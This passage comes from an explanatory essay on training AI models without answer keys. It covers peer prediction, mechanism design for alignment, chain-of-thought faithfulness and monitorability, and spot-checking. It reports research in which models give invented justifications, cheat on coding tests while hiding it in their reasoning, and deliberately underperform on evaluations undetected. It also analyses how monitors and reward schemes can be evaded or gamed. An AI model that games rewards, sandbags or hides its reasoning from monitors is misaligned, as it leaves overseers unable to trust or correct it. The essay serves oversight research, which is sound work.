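| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.15 | 0.24 |

Peer prediction with the best predictor beat every judge except the largest, but with the 7-billion-parameter predictor, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing a predictor by testing several on a small set of questions with known answers, so in practice their method needs a little ground truth.

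These correlations are all low, partly because each answer is either right or wrong while the scores vary continuously. Across whole fields, the correlation between average scores and average accuracy was 0.50. It was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Peer prediction therefore worked best in subjects where answers are easiest to check by other means.

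The size gap does not fully explain the results either. When a 0.36-billion-parameter predictor scored Qwen2.5-3B, the honest copy beat the deceptive one on 80% of questions, consistent with the theory. But the honest copy won about as often (81%) when a 7-billion-parameter predictor scored participants about a fifth of its size. When a 3-billion-parameter predictor scored 7-billion-parameter participants, the honest copy won only 44% of the time, which is below chance.

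### When every model makes the same mistake

Neither theorem guarantees that the answers are true. If all participants have learned the same misconception, honest participants will repeat it. Shared mistakes also raise the reward, because they make participants' answers easier to predict from one another.

The table compares several ways two participants might behave in the yes-or-no example. The third column gives the average payment if they earn 1 for each match. The last two columns give the average peer prediction score, the first using a predictor that has learned how the participants behave but cannot answer the question itself, and the second using one that always assumes honest, independent answers.

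| What both participants do | Correct answers | Payment for matching | Predictor that knows their habits | Predictor that assumes honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report separate clues honestly | 70% | 0.58 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Repeat one shared conclusion, right 70% of the time | 70% | 1.00 | 0.693 | 0.148 |
| Follow a hidden pattern in the question that has nothing to do with the answer | 50% | 1.00 | 0.693 | 0.148 |
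| Always say yes | 50% | 1.00 | 0 | 0.148 |
| Swap yes and no | 30% | 0.58 | 0.013 | 0.013 |

Two models with the same conclusion receive over 50 times the reward of two models with independent evidence, although the first pair's answers are no more accurate. The deliberation mechanism, by contrast, gives no reward for repeating what the supervisor already knows.

The hidden pattern is even worse because it earns just as much reward and carries no information about the correct answer. Theorem 1 does not cover this case because it assumes participants have nothing to report except their own answers. A good predictor would notice the pattern in the question and predict the resulting answer, which would reduce the score to zero. A very weak predictor leaves more patterns for participants to exploit, so the size gap that helps against instructed deception may hurt against models that learn from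 the reward.

Suppose one model can work out both the true answer and the answer the other models share, which is right only 70% of the time. If it reports the truth, its average score is 0.082. If it repeats the shared answer, it averages 0.336 while the predictor still predicts truthful answers and 0.693 once the predictor has adjusted. The model scores best by reporting what its peers will say, which is the human simulator problem with other models in place of the human. The theorem rules this out only by assuming that each participant has no information beyond its own answer.

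The closest Qiu and colleagues came to testing shared mistakes directly was varying how many of four Llama participants were deceptive. With Mistral-7B as the predictor, the deceptive participants scored lower when they were a minority and higher when they made up at least half the group. A predictor with 360 million parameters did better, but its results were mixed when three of the four participants were deceptive.

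One experiment tested whether the method merely rewards similarity. It used equal numbers of honest and deceptive models from three companies, and weak predictors still worked better, so resemblance to the majority doesn't fully explain the result. But deceptive models that each invent their own false answers are harder to predict from one another than honest models that share a misconception, so the experiment provides little evidence about the more dangerous case.

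### Empty agreement

The fourth row of the table, where everyone always says yes, is an uninformative equilibrium. In the restaurant example, if every customer reports being satisfied whatever they thought of the meal, each earns 0.715 under Kong and colleagues' payments, compared with an average of 0.52 when everyone is honest. No customer gains by being the only one to report dissatisfaction. (The paper's text gives the payoff as 1, which does not match its payment table.) When participants have two possible signals, this type of mechanism has between seven and nine equilibria, one of which is honesty.

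Subtracting the predictor's initial prediction can remove the reward for empty agreement, but only if that prediction reflects how the participants are actually answering. If the predictor already assigns a probability of 1 to the target saying yes, the source's answer cannot raise that probability and the score is zero. If its predictions still assume honest answers, empty agreement scores 0.148, more than ten times the score for honesty.

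To help the predictor, Qiu and colleagues show it earlier questions with the source's and target's answers before it makes a prediction. If the target has always given the same reply, a competent predictor would expect that reply again. A few examples may not be enough for a very small model, particularly if the empty answers are long and vary in wording.

Kong and colleagues instead fine a participant whenever all the other participants give the same report. Participants can't avoid the fine by changing their own reports, so it lowers the pay of unanimous groups without changing any individual's incentives. Combined with a suitable scoring rule, the fine makes honesty the highest-paying equilibrium.

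This only works in groups large enough that honest participants rarely all agree. Kong and colleagues calculate that at most 30 participants are needed when the chance of a favourable signal is between 50% and 90%. It cannot work with two. If models share their mistakes, honest models will often all agree however large the group is, and they would be fined too.

A mechanism can also collect more information from each participant. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, ask participants for their signal and a forecast of the others' reports. Their mechanism pays individuals for agreeing and the whole group for disagreeing. Participants who know one another's dishonest strategy will use that knowledge to agree, which reduces the group's payment. Participants therefore earn more by being honest than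 in any other equilibrium where everyone uses the same strategy, with one exception.

### Why swapped labels survive

The exception is relabelling, as in the last row of the table. If everyone swaps yes and no, their answers predict one another exactly as well.

No payment rule based only on the reports can always pay more for honesty than for swapping labels. Suppose 60% of diners are satisfied in one town and 40% in another. If everyone in the first town swaps the labels, their reports look the same as honest reports from the second, and vice versa. Any rule that pays honest diners more than label-swappers in the first town must therefore pay them less in the second. Kong and Schoenebeck prove a general version of this for mechanisms without access to the prior. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) reaches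 the same limit and concludes that the best possible mechanism pays more for honesty than for any other strategy except relabelling.

The mechanism of Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett avoids the limit because it uses a known prior and requires one signal to be more common than the other. If the principal knows that 60% of diners are satisfied, but only 40% report being satisfied, the principal can detect the swap. The prior is a form of ground truth, although it concerns the average restaurant and not the one in question.

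A complete swap of yes and no is unlikely to arise by accident in training. Kong and Schoenebeck regard relabelling as unnatural because it requires so much coordination among people. Copies of one model coordinate more easily, but they start out using words in the ordinary way. If half the copies had swapped their labels, one copy's answer would not help predict another's, and the score would be zero. Gradual training would have to pass through that point to reach a complete swap.

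A partial shift in meaning is more plausible. Suppose a group of models gradually comes to call a plan "safe" when it would pass the usual tests. Their answers would be at least as predictable as before, because the tests are easier to anticipate than the plan's real effects. A developer who looked only at the scores would not notice the shift.

### Rewards from a majority vote

A simpler way to train without an answer key is to sample many answers from one model and reward those that match the most common one. This method needs no predictor. Qiu and colleagues point out that it works only when there are few possible answers, and that two participants who disagree produce a tie.

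Training a model on its own majority vote can improve it at first. Suppose a model faces 100 yes-or-no questions. It answers correctly 70% of the time on 60 of them and 30% on the other 40, so its accuracy is 54%. With many samples, the majority is right on the first 60 questions and wrong on the rest. Training the model to follow the majority raises its accuracy to 60%, but also makes it certain of 40 wrong answers. The reward cannot correct these errors because the model's samples no longer differ.

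Further training can make the model worse. On a hard open-ended question, the most popular answer may get only 20% of the votes, so an honest attempt receives an average reward of 0.2. If the model learns to answer "0" to every question of this kind, all its samples match and it receives a reward of 1. Since the same weights produce all its answers, the habit may spread to questions that it used to get right. The reward would continue to rise while accuracy fell, much as happened in the mathematics experiment with an unopposed solver.

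Peer prediction partly protects against this collapse. A predictor that has learned to expect "0" gives no reward for it, whereas a majority vote gives the full reward. The protection depends on updating the predictor during training, and it does not help with the 40 wrong answers, which follow the questions closely and would still score highly. The consistency column in the earlier table suggests that how well answers fit together is a fairly weak signal of correctness, with a correlation of 0.15 at best.

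### Rewards that depend on what the designer knows

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) proves much more favourable results under stronger assumptions. The mechanism designer wants AI agents both to report honestly and to act well, but does not know what the agents want or what they can do.

In an example from their section on peer discipline, two agents can each act or hold back. The human wants both to act in a good state and hold back in a bad one, and the states are equally likely. Both agents always prefer to act. In the good state, each receives the signal *H*. In the bad state, one of them, chosen at random, receives *L* and the other receives *H*. An agent with *H* therefore believes there is a two-thirds chance that the other has *H*, while an agent with *L* is certain of it.

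The designer knows these beliefs, so it can treat each report as a forecast of the other agent's report and reward it with a proper scoring rule. On average, an agent with *H* earns 5/9 by reporting *H* and 1/3 by reporting *L*, while an agent with *L* earns 1 by reporting *L* and 7/9 by reporting *H*. The designer also subtracts from the reward any benefit the agent gets from the action it is told to take, and gives an infinitely negative reward for any other action. The agents then have no reason to lie or disobey, and the human gets the right action every time.

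Bergemann and colleagues show that the same method can implement any behaviour the agents are capable of. Three assumptions do most of the work:

- Agents that differ in any relevant way must hold different beliefs about the others.
- The designer must know which beliefs go with which type of agent.
- Rewards must cost nothing and have no upper limit.

The last assumption suits AI training, but the rewards may have to be very large. If one type of agent believes there is a 67% chance that its partner has *H* and another type believes the chance is 66%, the rewards must be scaled by 5,000 times the most an agent could gain from lying. Training software that clips or rescales rewards would undo the guarantee.

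The result also covers only one equilibrium. Suppose the first agent always reports *L* and the second always reports *H*, whatever signals they receive. The first earns 1 and would get 7/9 by switching. The second earns 1/9 and would lose 1 by switching. Neither gains by switching, so this is also an equilibrium, but in it the designer always tells both to hold back and the human gets the wrong action half the time. Bergemann and colleagues present peer discipline as a benchmark and acknowledge that practical mechanisms should depend less on the fine details of what agents believe about one another.

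Another proposed scheme rewards two agents based on the difference between their actions. If one agent is biased upward and the size of its bias determines how far the other is biased downward, the difference reveals both biases and the rewards can cancel them. The result doesn't cover agents biased in the same direction, so it again leaves out errors that models share.

### A weak monitor over a strong model

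The paper also models a weak monitor in charge of a strong actor. The correct action is a number between 0 and 1 that only the actor can see. Each has a preferred action equal to that number plus a bias, and their biases differ. The monitor can see the actor's bias, perhaps by reading the actor's reasoning.

Bergemann and colleagues compare three powers the human could give the monitor: to approve or reject the actor's involvement, to limit the permitted actions, or to set the actor's reward. The table uses their formulas for a monitor with a bias of 0.1. The loss is the average squared distance from the correct action.

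| Monitor's power | Loss if the actor's bias is 0.3 | Loss if the actor is unbiased |
|---|---|---|
| No actor, action fixed at 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Approve or reject | 0.090 | 0 |
| Limit the permitted actions | 0.063 | 0.003 |
| Set the reward | 0.010 | 0.010 |

A monitor with more power can correct a biased actor, but it can also impose its own bias on an unbiased one. A monitor that has only the power to approve can be worse than having no actor at all, because it approves an actor whose bias is closer to its own than the human would like.

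The paper then describes a set of rewards that leads to exactly the correct action, even if the human knows only an upper limit on the monitor's bias. The monitor reports the actor's bias, and the rewards offset the reported amount. The designer also adds rewards for two extreme actions far outside the normal range. The actor prefers one of these only when the monitor has misreported the actor's bias. Either action would be very bad for the monitor, so it reports the bias accurately.

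The scheme assumes that the monitor knows the actor's bias exactly. Suppose the monitor's bias is at most 0.1, the upper extreme action is 1.6, and the monitor honestly underestimates the actor's bias by 0.05. The actor then chooses 1.6 in one case out of twenty, and the average loss is 0.022, more than twice the loss when the biased monitor sets the reward. So although the human no longer needs ground truth about the question, the scheme still depends on the monitor having ground truth about the actor's motives, which may be just as hard to obtain.

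### What explanations could add

Peer prediction can already score explanations. The answers Qiu and colleagues used were mostly 300 to 1,000 words long and included the model's reasoning, so the reasoning influenced the score more than the conclusion did. However, the predictor has to predict the target's exact words, so a source can earn credit for sharing the target's style as well as its evidence.

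Explanations would be more useful if they told the predictor what the participants have in common. If two rationales cite the same document, the developer could give that document to the predictor before it makes either prediction. The score would then be

ln P(target's answer | source's answer, shared document) − ln P(target's answer | shared document).

The source would no longer earn anything for repeating what both models had read, which would bring peer prediction closer to the deliberation mechanism, which rewards new information. The change would not help when both models acquired the same misconception in training and do not mention it.

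A rationale could also let a model raise its score by contradicting a common mistake. In the earlier example, a model knows the truth while most of its peers hold a belief that is right 70% of the time. If one target in ten also knows the truth, and the predictor understands what it reads, the source's average score depends on what the source reveals.

| What the source reports | Average score |
|---|---|
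| The truth only | 0.110 |
| The common belief only | 0.558 |
| The truth, and what most others believe | 0.596 |

If the source can give only a single answer, it scores highest by repeating the common belief. If it can explain that the answer is no but that most models will answer yes, and why, including the truth raises its score slightly. This gain comes entirely from the few target models that also have the correct answer.

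Rationales may also make relabelling harder, because a model would have to change the meaning of its words throughout the explanation. The impossibility result still applies if the predictor sees only what the participants write, but not if it can also check an explanation against the documents it cites or a few questions with known answers, because these show what the words are supposed to mean.

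## Whether rewarded explanations are the model's real reasons

Checking an explanation against the documents it cites can show that the evidence is real, but not that the model used it to reach its answer.

An explanation may be truthful because it discloses the information that justifies a belief, or because it describes the computation that produced an answer. Srinivasan and colleagues model only the first kind of truthfulness. Their experts are ideal reasoners, so there is never any doubt about how an expert gets from evidence to belief. Language models are not ideal reasoners, and the people who oversee them often need to know how a model reached one answer to predict its next one.

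Suppose a model assesses a loan application. The applicant's income, debts and payment record justify a 30% chance of repayment, and their postcode adds no information beyond those facts. The model reports 30% and describes the financial records accurately. Its explanation gives a later expert everything relevant, as the deliberation mechanism requires. But suppose the model reached 30% from the postcode alone, because applicants from there were usually poor risks in its training data. The explanation then misdescribes how the model reached its estimate, and the next applicant from that postcode will also get 30%, even if their records justify 90%.

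The mechanism pays the same for any rationale that fits the reported belief, so it cannot detect whether the rationale was the real reason for that belief. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that the mechanism could also collect reasoning chains for training language models, but their theorems would not show that those chains describe how anyone reasoned.

### How often written reasoning mentions the cause

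Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. Researchers call this text faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. They cannot easily observe that process, so they look for signs of it in the model's behaviour.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (April 2025), Anthropic researchers gave models test questions with hints about the answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, according to the Brazilian news report *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (Exame, 2026). In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models often invented justifications for those answers and left out the hint.

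*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports a later, broader test in which Young found faithfulness rates from 39.7% to 89.9% across 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. A model's training predicted its faithfulness rate better than its size did.

These rates depend heavily on the test. Zaman and Srivastava argued in July 2026 that a hint can influence the written steps without being named in them. For some models, according to Exame, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful under other measures. If that applied to a model that mentions the hint 25% of the time, more than 62% of its explanations would count as faithful.

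*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tests models without hints by looking for inconsistencies in their answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked whether the second is longer, with a plausible argument each time. Models that reason at length did better but were still not entirely faithful.

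Researchers can also alter the chain of thought. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes early experiments that cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it. If a serious mistake in one step doesn't change the answer, the model probably did not rely on that step. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites an experiment in which corrupted steps stopped affecting the answer about 70–85% of the way through the chain. The text after that point may only present a decision the model has already made.

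Even a good test may not represent ordinary use. In November 2026, OpenAI examined how often six models wrote that they suspected someone was evaluating them. According to Exame, the rate ranged across models from 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, but from only 4.6% to 23.5% of the episodes studied from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A model that reasons differently when it suspects a test may also explain itself differently.

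### Whether a monitor can use the reasoning

An overseer may not need a complete account of the model's computation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out, even if the rest of its reasoning is inaccurate. Conversely, *Lie to Me* cites work in which models appeared faithful but were hard to monitor because they omitted key factors.

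Reading a model's reasoning often helps a monitor, and OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes it as potentially far more effective than watching only actions and outputs. But it can also make a monitor worse. In a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra checked records in which the earlier GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. Exame reports that the monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. The published figures do not include the number of records or a reason for the decline. The reasoning may have persuaded the monitor, as arguments persuaded the judges in earlier experiments. The institute also warns that related models may share blind spots.

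Monitoring a model's reasoning is less reliable if the model can choose what that reasoning reveals. In March 2026, researchers from OpenAI and three universities tested whether models can do this, using instructions such as to answer a genetics question without writing the word "chromosome" in the chain of thought. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* (2026), most of the models followed such instructions in under 10% of cases, but they followed instructions about the final output in 37.8–69.3% of cases. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented the result as reassuring.

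That reassurance ended in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which followed such instructions in 60.9% of cases where its reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives comparable figures of 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra acknowledges that the model is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text, and Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. OpenAI still concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

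OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they control what they write. Better base models and some changes in architecture improved unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase control. The March study found that reinforcement learning with checkable answers reduced control, so the effect probably depends on the kind of training. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies.

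### Why paying for explanations conflicts with present practice

Developers try to keep the chain of thought useful by not rewarding its content. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper with authors from several laboratories and institutes, called monitorability a fragile opportunity and urged developers to consider how their decisions might affect it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation, or safety cases, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI describes monitorability as a core pillar of these safety cases.

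OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally departed from this practice by letting automated graders read the chain of thought during part of the training of some recent models. It presented evidence that this had not damaged monitorability. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

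Caution is warranted because training on what the reasoning says can change the text without changing the behaviour it used to reveal, which makes the reasoning look better but less informative to a monitor. The deliberation mechanism applies this pressure if its reader sees the chain of thought, because it rewards the text for its effect on the reader rather than for describing what the model did.

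Reasoning can also become less faithful when it is not rewarded. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites an experiment in which reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10–14 points while accuracy stayed the same. Developers therefore have reason to look for rewards that improve explanations without encouraging concealment.

### Rewarding a separate explanation

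One option is to keep the explanation separate from the reasoning. The model reasons in a private chain of thought, gives its answer and then writes a rationale for the reader. The training software applies the reader's reward only to the rationale, and a monitor reads the private reasoning without affecting any reward.

This arrangement suits the deliberation mechanism because later experts need the evidence, not a record of the model's thinking. The March 2026 results also support keeping the two texts separate, since the models tested had much more control over their output than over their reasoning. A reward that encourages polished text should do less damage if it applies to the output, which models already polish.

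The same results show that the rationale is weaker evidence of how the model reached its answer, because it is the text that a model can shape most easily. *Lie to Me* cites a study by Xiong and colleagues which found that internal reasoning may be more faithful than visible output. A developer who adopts this option has to treat the rationale mainly as a disclosure of evidence and rely on the private reasoning for oversight.

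The separation is also incomplete. The same weights produce both texts, so habits that a model learns while writing rationales may spread to its reasoning. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) note in *Monitorability Is Trainable* that both direct and indirect training pressure can reshape the chain of thought. A developer might try to detect invented rationales by comparing them with the private reasoning, but if a mismatch lowers the reward, the model can avoid the penalty by changing either text. Training then puts pressure on the reasoning again.

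A model may also act without writing any reasoning first. Financial Express reports that some of Astra's successful simulated attacks contained only commands to its tools, with no reasoning tokens. A model could still write a fluent rationale afterward, but a monitor would have no earlier text to check it against.

### Rewarding explanations that predict the model's answers

A developer could instead reward an explanation for helping a reader predict what the model will do. Anwar and colleagues tested a closely related idea, in which the reasoning has to make the model's answer to the same question easier to predict.

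For each question, the model writes several chains of thought, each followed by an answer. The software then calculates how probable each answer would be after its own reasoning and after the reasoning from the other attempts. The reward is

ln P(answer | its own reasoning) − ln (average of P(answer | reasoning) over all the attempts),

divided by the length of the answer. Suppose there are four attempts, and a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after each of the others. The average is 0.35, so the reward is ln(0.8/0.35) = 0.83. If the answer is equally likely after all four chains, the reward is zero, because the reasoning made no difference.

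This resembles a peer prediction score, with the model's reasoning as the source and its own answer as the target. It needs neither ground truth nor a monitor, so the model has no monitor to learn to evade. The model could still improve its score by giving words a private meaning. To discourage this, Anwar and colleagues penalise changes in how the model gets from a given chain of thought to an answer. They also stop rewarding improvement in the chains that are already most informative, so that training concentrates on the others.

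One experiment started with a small model that cheated on programming tasks and hid this in its reasoning. It wrote programs that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. The table shows averages over several training runs for each version of the method.

| | Before | Reward alone | Reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that cheated | 86.3% | 10.7% | 26.6% |
| Programs that passed the hidden tests | 11.2% | 20.7% | 48.6% |
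| Cheating programs that the monitor caught | 1.4% | 54.5% | 37.4% |
| Other programs that the monitor wrongly flagged | 2.9% | 20.1% | 3.9% |

With the penalty, the share of all programs that cheated and escaped the monitor fell from about 85% to about 17%. Most of the drop came from the model cheating less. The monitor still missed over 60% of the remaining cheating, so the training only partly restored the connection between the model's reasoning and its behaviour.

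Anwar and colleagues also partly repaired the reasoning of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, after training it to write less. A judge model rated how completely and clearly each chain of thought led to the answer. On a set of difficult science questions, the average rating had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The new training recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the loss. These ratings measure whether the text is enough to justify the answer, so a convincing justification could score just as well even if it didn't reflect the model's real reasons.

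In the loan example, suppose the biased model gives the same answer on every attempt. The reward is then zero whether every chain of thought cites the payment record or every one cites the postcode, so training does not favour the true explanation.

To distinguish a true explanation from a false one, a reader would have to predict the model's answers to other questions. Suppose the model has assessed an applicant, and the reader must predict whether the assessment would change if the same applicant lived elsewhere. Without an explanation, the reader puts the chance at 50%. An explanation that mentions the postcode raises it to 90%, and one that mentions only the financial records lowers it to 10%. If the assessment does change, the true explanation raises the reader's log score by 0.588 and the false one lowers it by 1.609.

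This reward requires no ground truth about the loan, because the prediction can be checked against the model's own behaviour. Reversed questions, like the one about the rivers, would work the same way. A reader who believes the argument for the first answer should expect the model to answer no to the reversed question. If the model answers yes again, the explanation gets a low score.

The main difficulty is choosing the other questions. If postcode and finances point in the same direction in 19 out of 20 test cases, both explanations predict those cases equally well, and the true one's advantage falls to about 0.11 per case. A developer who already suspected the postcode could write better cases, but explanations are most valuable for revealing influences that nobody suspected. Each test case also requires another answer from the model and another prediction from the reader, which makes training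 more expensive.

The model can also get a higher reward by changing its behaviour to match its explanation. Anwar and colleagues call this replacement, and use revelation for cases where the model keeps its behaviour and describes it more openly. Replacement is welcome if the model stops using the postcode. It is harmful if the model starts refusing everyone who has ever missed a payment, which it might do because such a crude rule is easy to explain and predict. The developer would need a separate measure of accuracy to tell these two cases apart.

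### Rewarding explanations that a weaker model can check

The remaining option is for the developer to reward an explanation only if a less capable model can check it and confirm that it supports the answer, whether or not it describes the computation that produced the answer. A proof's validity doesn't depend on how the model found it, so the model's real reasons matter much less when a checker can verify every step.

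The evidence for training on a monitor's verdicts is weak so far. Anwar and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDermott and colleagues that rewarded models directly when a monitor judged them accurately, and found limited and inconsistent gains. They suggest that a right-or-wrong signal may contain too little information about how the model should change its text. A checker that marks individual steps would give more guidance. But the debate experiments described earlier suggest that a weak checker also has to resist spurious arguments, and the model can learn to exploit a checker that stays fixed.

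Requiring checkable arguments may also reduce accuracy. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly but can write a checkable argument for only 75 of those answers. It gets no reward for the other 15, and training may lead it to stop using the methods that produced them. The loss would probably be greatest for forecasts and other judgements that rest more on experience than on explicit steps.

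For the loan model, a checker would catch the worst errors. When an applicant with excellent records gets 30%, the model must either misreport the records or give an argument that doesn't support its number, and a checker with access to the records can detect both. The bias can persist where the evidence leaves room for judgement. If the records could justify anything from 40% to 60%, the model can report 40% for one postcode and 60% for another, and the checker will accept each explanation. A developer could find this only by comparing the model's answers across similar applicants.

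## How much ground truth has to be added back

Even when developers can't find the true answer to every question, they can often find it for a few by paying for a careful investigation or waiting for an event. Doing this for a random sample of questions is called spot-checking. Suppose the principal spot-checks a share *s* of the questions and pays for reports on those according to the true answer. It scores the remaining reports against its own final belief.

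### An expert who faces occasional checks

The figures in this example are an illustration, not a published result. An expert believes that the probability of "yes" is 0.7. The principal starts at 0.5 and adopts whatever the expert reports, and no other experts follow. The expert does not know which questions the principal will check. If it reports *q*, its average payment is

*s* × [0.7 ln(*q*/0.5) + 0.3 ln((1 − *q*)/0.5)] + (1 − *s*) × [*q* ln(*q*/0.5) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/0.5)].

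The first bracket is the payment on checked questions, which is highest at 0.7. The second is the payment on unchecked questions, which rises as the report approaches certainty because the principal always agrees with it. The best report satisfies

*s*(*q* − 0.7)/(*q*(1 − *q*)) = (1 − *s*) ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)).

At that point, a little more exaggeration would lose as much on the checked questions as it gained on the others.

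| Share checked | Best report | Payment for the best report | Payment for honesty | Change in the principal's true log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.99 | 0.506 | 0.082 | −0.820 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.148 | 0.082 | −0.069 |
| 90% | 0.72 | 0.083 | 0.082 | 0.081 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.082 | 0.082 | 0.082 |

When the principal checks half the questions, the report that earns the expert the most leaves the principal worse off than keeping its initial forecast of 0.5. The principal has to check about 58% of the questions before consulting this expert helps. At any rate below 100%, the expert earns more by exaggerating at least slightly, because a tiny overstatement barely lowers its payment on checked questions but raises it more on the others.

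With 10% checked, claiming 0.02 also earns 0.33, four times as much as an honest report, although the expert thinks "yes" is more likely. Because training moves in small steps, a model whose reports started below about 0.47 would move towards 0.02, the wrong answer, instead of towards 0.7.

Honest successors dilute the exaggeration. In the earlier example, a claim of 0.9 became unprofitable with eleven of them. Checking 10% of questions lowers that number to ten, and checking 50% lowers it to five. The claim is profitable only if the share of questions left unchecked, multiplied by the share of the exaggeration that remains, is more than 35%.

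The principal can also scale up the payments on the questions it checks. If it checks 10% of the questions and multiplies those payments by 9, the best report is 0.90, the same as if it had checked half. Multiplying them by 81 lowers the best report to 0.72, but no finite multiple lowers it to exactly 0.70.

The idea of combining rare checks with large penalties comes from the economics of crime. In Gary Becker's "Rational Offender" model, an offender compares the gain from a crime with the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. The LessWrong post *alignment as equilibrium design* takes this model as its starting point for AI alignment.

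This approach works better for false explanations than for slightly exaggerated probabilities. In the earlier example of the invented interview, the lie earned 0.123 nats more than the truth under the self-resolving payment. If the principal verifies one cited source in ten, a fine of about 1.3 nats for an invented source makes the lie unprofitable. The principal can't fine an expert in the same way for saying 0.72 instead of 0.70, because no single outcome shows that the report was exaggerated.

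### A flat fee for everything else

A simpler solution is to pay a flat fee for unchecked reports instead of scoring them against the principal's belief. The expert's report then affects its payment only on checked questions, so 0.70 is the best report even if the principal checks only 1% of them.

The checking rate still matters if experts have to make an effort. If writing an explanation takes effort worth *c*, the payment scale must be above about 12*c* when the principal checks every question, and above about 122*c* when it checks one in ten. At the higher scale, the expert gains 41*c* or owes 62*c* on each checked question. *Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that payments to people usually can't be negative, which rules out harsh penalties. Training rewards can be negative, so they allow such penalties.

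In training, a flat fee gives the algorithm nothing to learn from, so the developer can leave out the unchecked questions. The method is then ordinary training with ground truth on a random sample of the questions. If the developer can afford such a sample, the self-resolving reward is hard to justify, because adding it to the checked rewards introduces an incentive to exaggerate.

### Why scoring peers can require more checks

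The unchecked reports could instead earn peer prediction rewards, which depend on how they compare with other experts' reports. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) proved in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that this can increase the number of checks needed, even though it uses more information.

The main example is students grading one another's essays. A student can read an essay carefully, which takes effort, or glance at its length, formatting and grammar. These features may have little to do with quality, but students who rely on them will agree with one another. A payment rule based only on the grades cannot distinguish this agreement from agreement that comes from careful reading.

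Suppose that half the essays deserve to pass and that teaching assistants always grade correctly. Careful students are right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Formatting is unrelated to quality, but everyone judges it the same way. A matching grade earns 10 points, and the effort of reading carefully is equivalent to losing 1 point.

Careful reading raises the chance of matching the assistant's grade from 50% to 80%, which is worth 3 points on a checked essay. If the fee for unchecked essays is flat, careful reading is worth the effort when the assistants check more than a third of the essays.

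Now suppose students earn 10 points on unchecked essays for matching another student. If everyone reads carefully, two students agree 68% of the time and earn 6.8 points on average. If everyone relies on formatting, they always agree and earn 10. The checks have to make up for this difference as well as the effort of careful reading. Students are better off all reading carefully only if the assistants check more than 68% of the essays.

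The comparison depends on how strong a guarantee the principal wants. In this example, careful reading is an equilibrium under peer scoring even without checks, because a student who expects everyone else to read carefully does best to do the same. The extra checks are needed to make the careful-reading equilibrium pay more than the formatting equilibrium. The flat-fee method gives a stronger guarantee, because each student does best to read carefully whatever the others do.

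The theorem of Gao and colleagues applies when the lazy equilibrium exists and would pay everyone more than the honest one if effort were free and nobody checked. They show that this condition holds for many peer prediction mechanisms, under further assumptions about the signals and the scoring. *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2020), a summary of the later journal version, reports that the designers of the flat-fee method also found it effective in practice, over three years of a large class.

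### What later work has answered

Xu and colleagues argue that this pessimistic result depends on how the 2016 model sets payments. The model fixes the reward for a checked answer, although a principal could check less often and pay more. It also adds up payments task by task, whereas tournaments, which pay people according to their rank, often motivate effort better. And it assumes that everyone who makes no effort receives the same signal.

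Mechanisms can be compared by their spot check equivalence, which is the share of tasks a simple spot-checker would have to check to motivate people as well as the mechanism does. In a simulation, 50 workers labelled 500 items, with five workers per item. When the target was 60% of full effort, two simple peer prediction methods did better than checking 60% of the items, and three more complex ones did slightly worse than checking 50%. Peer prediction did much worse when the target was low effort, because peers who make little effort give noisy answers to compare against.

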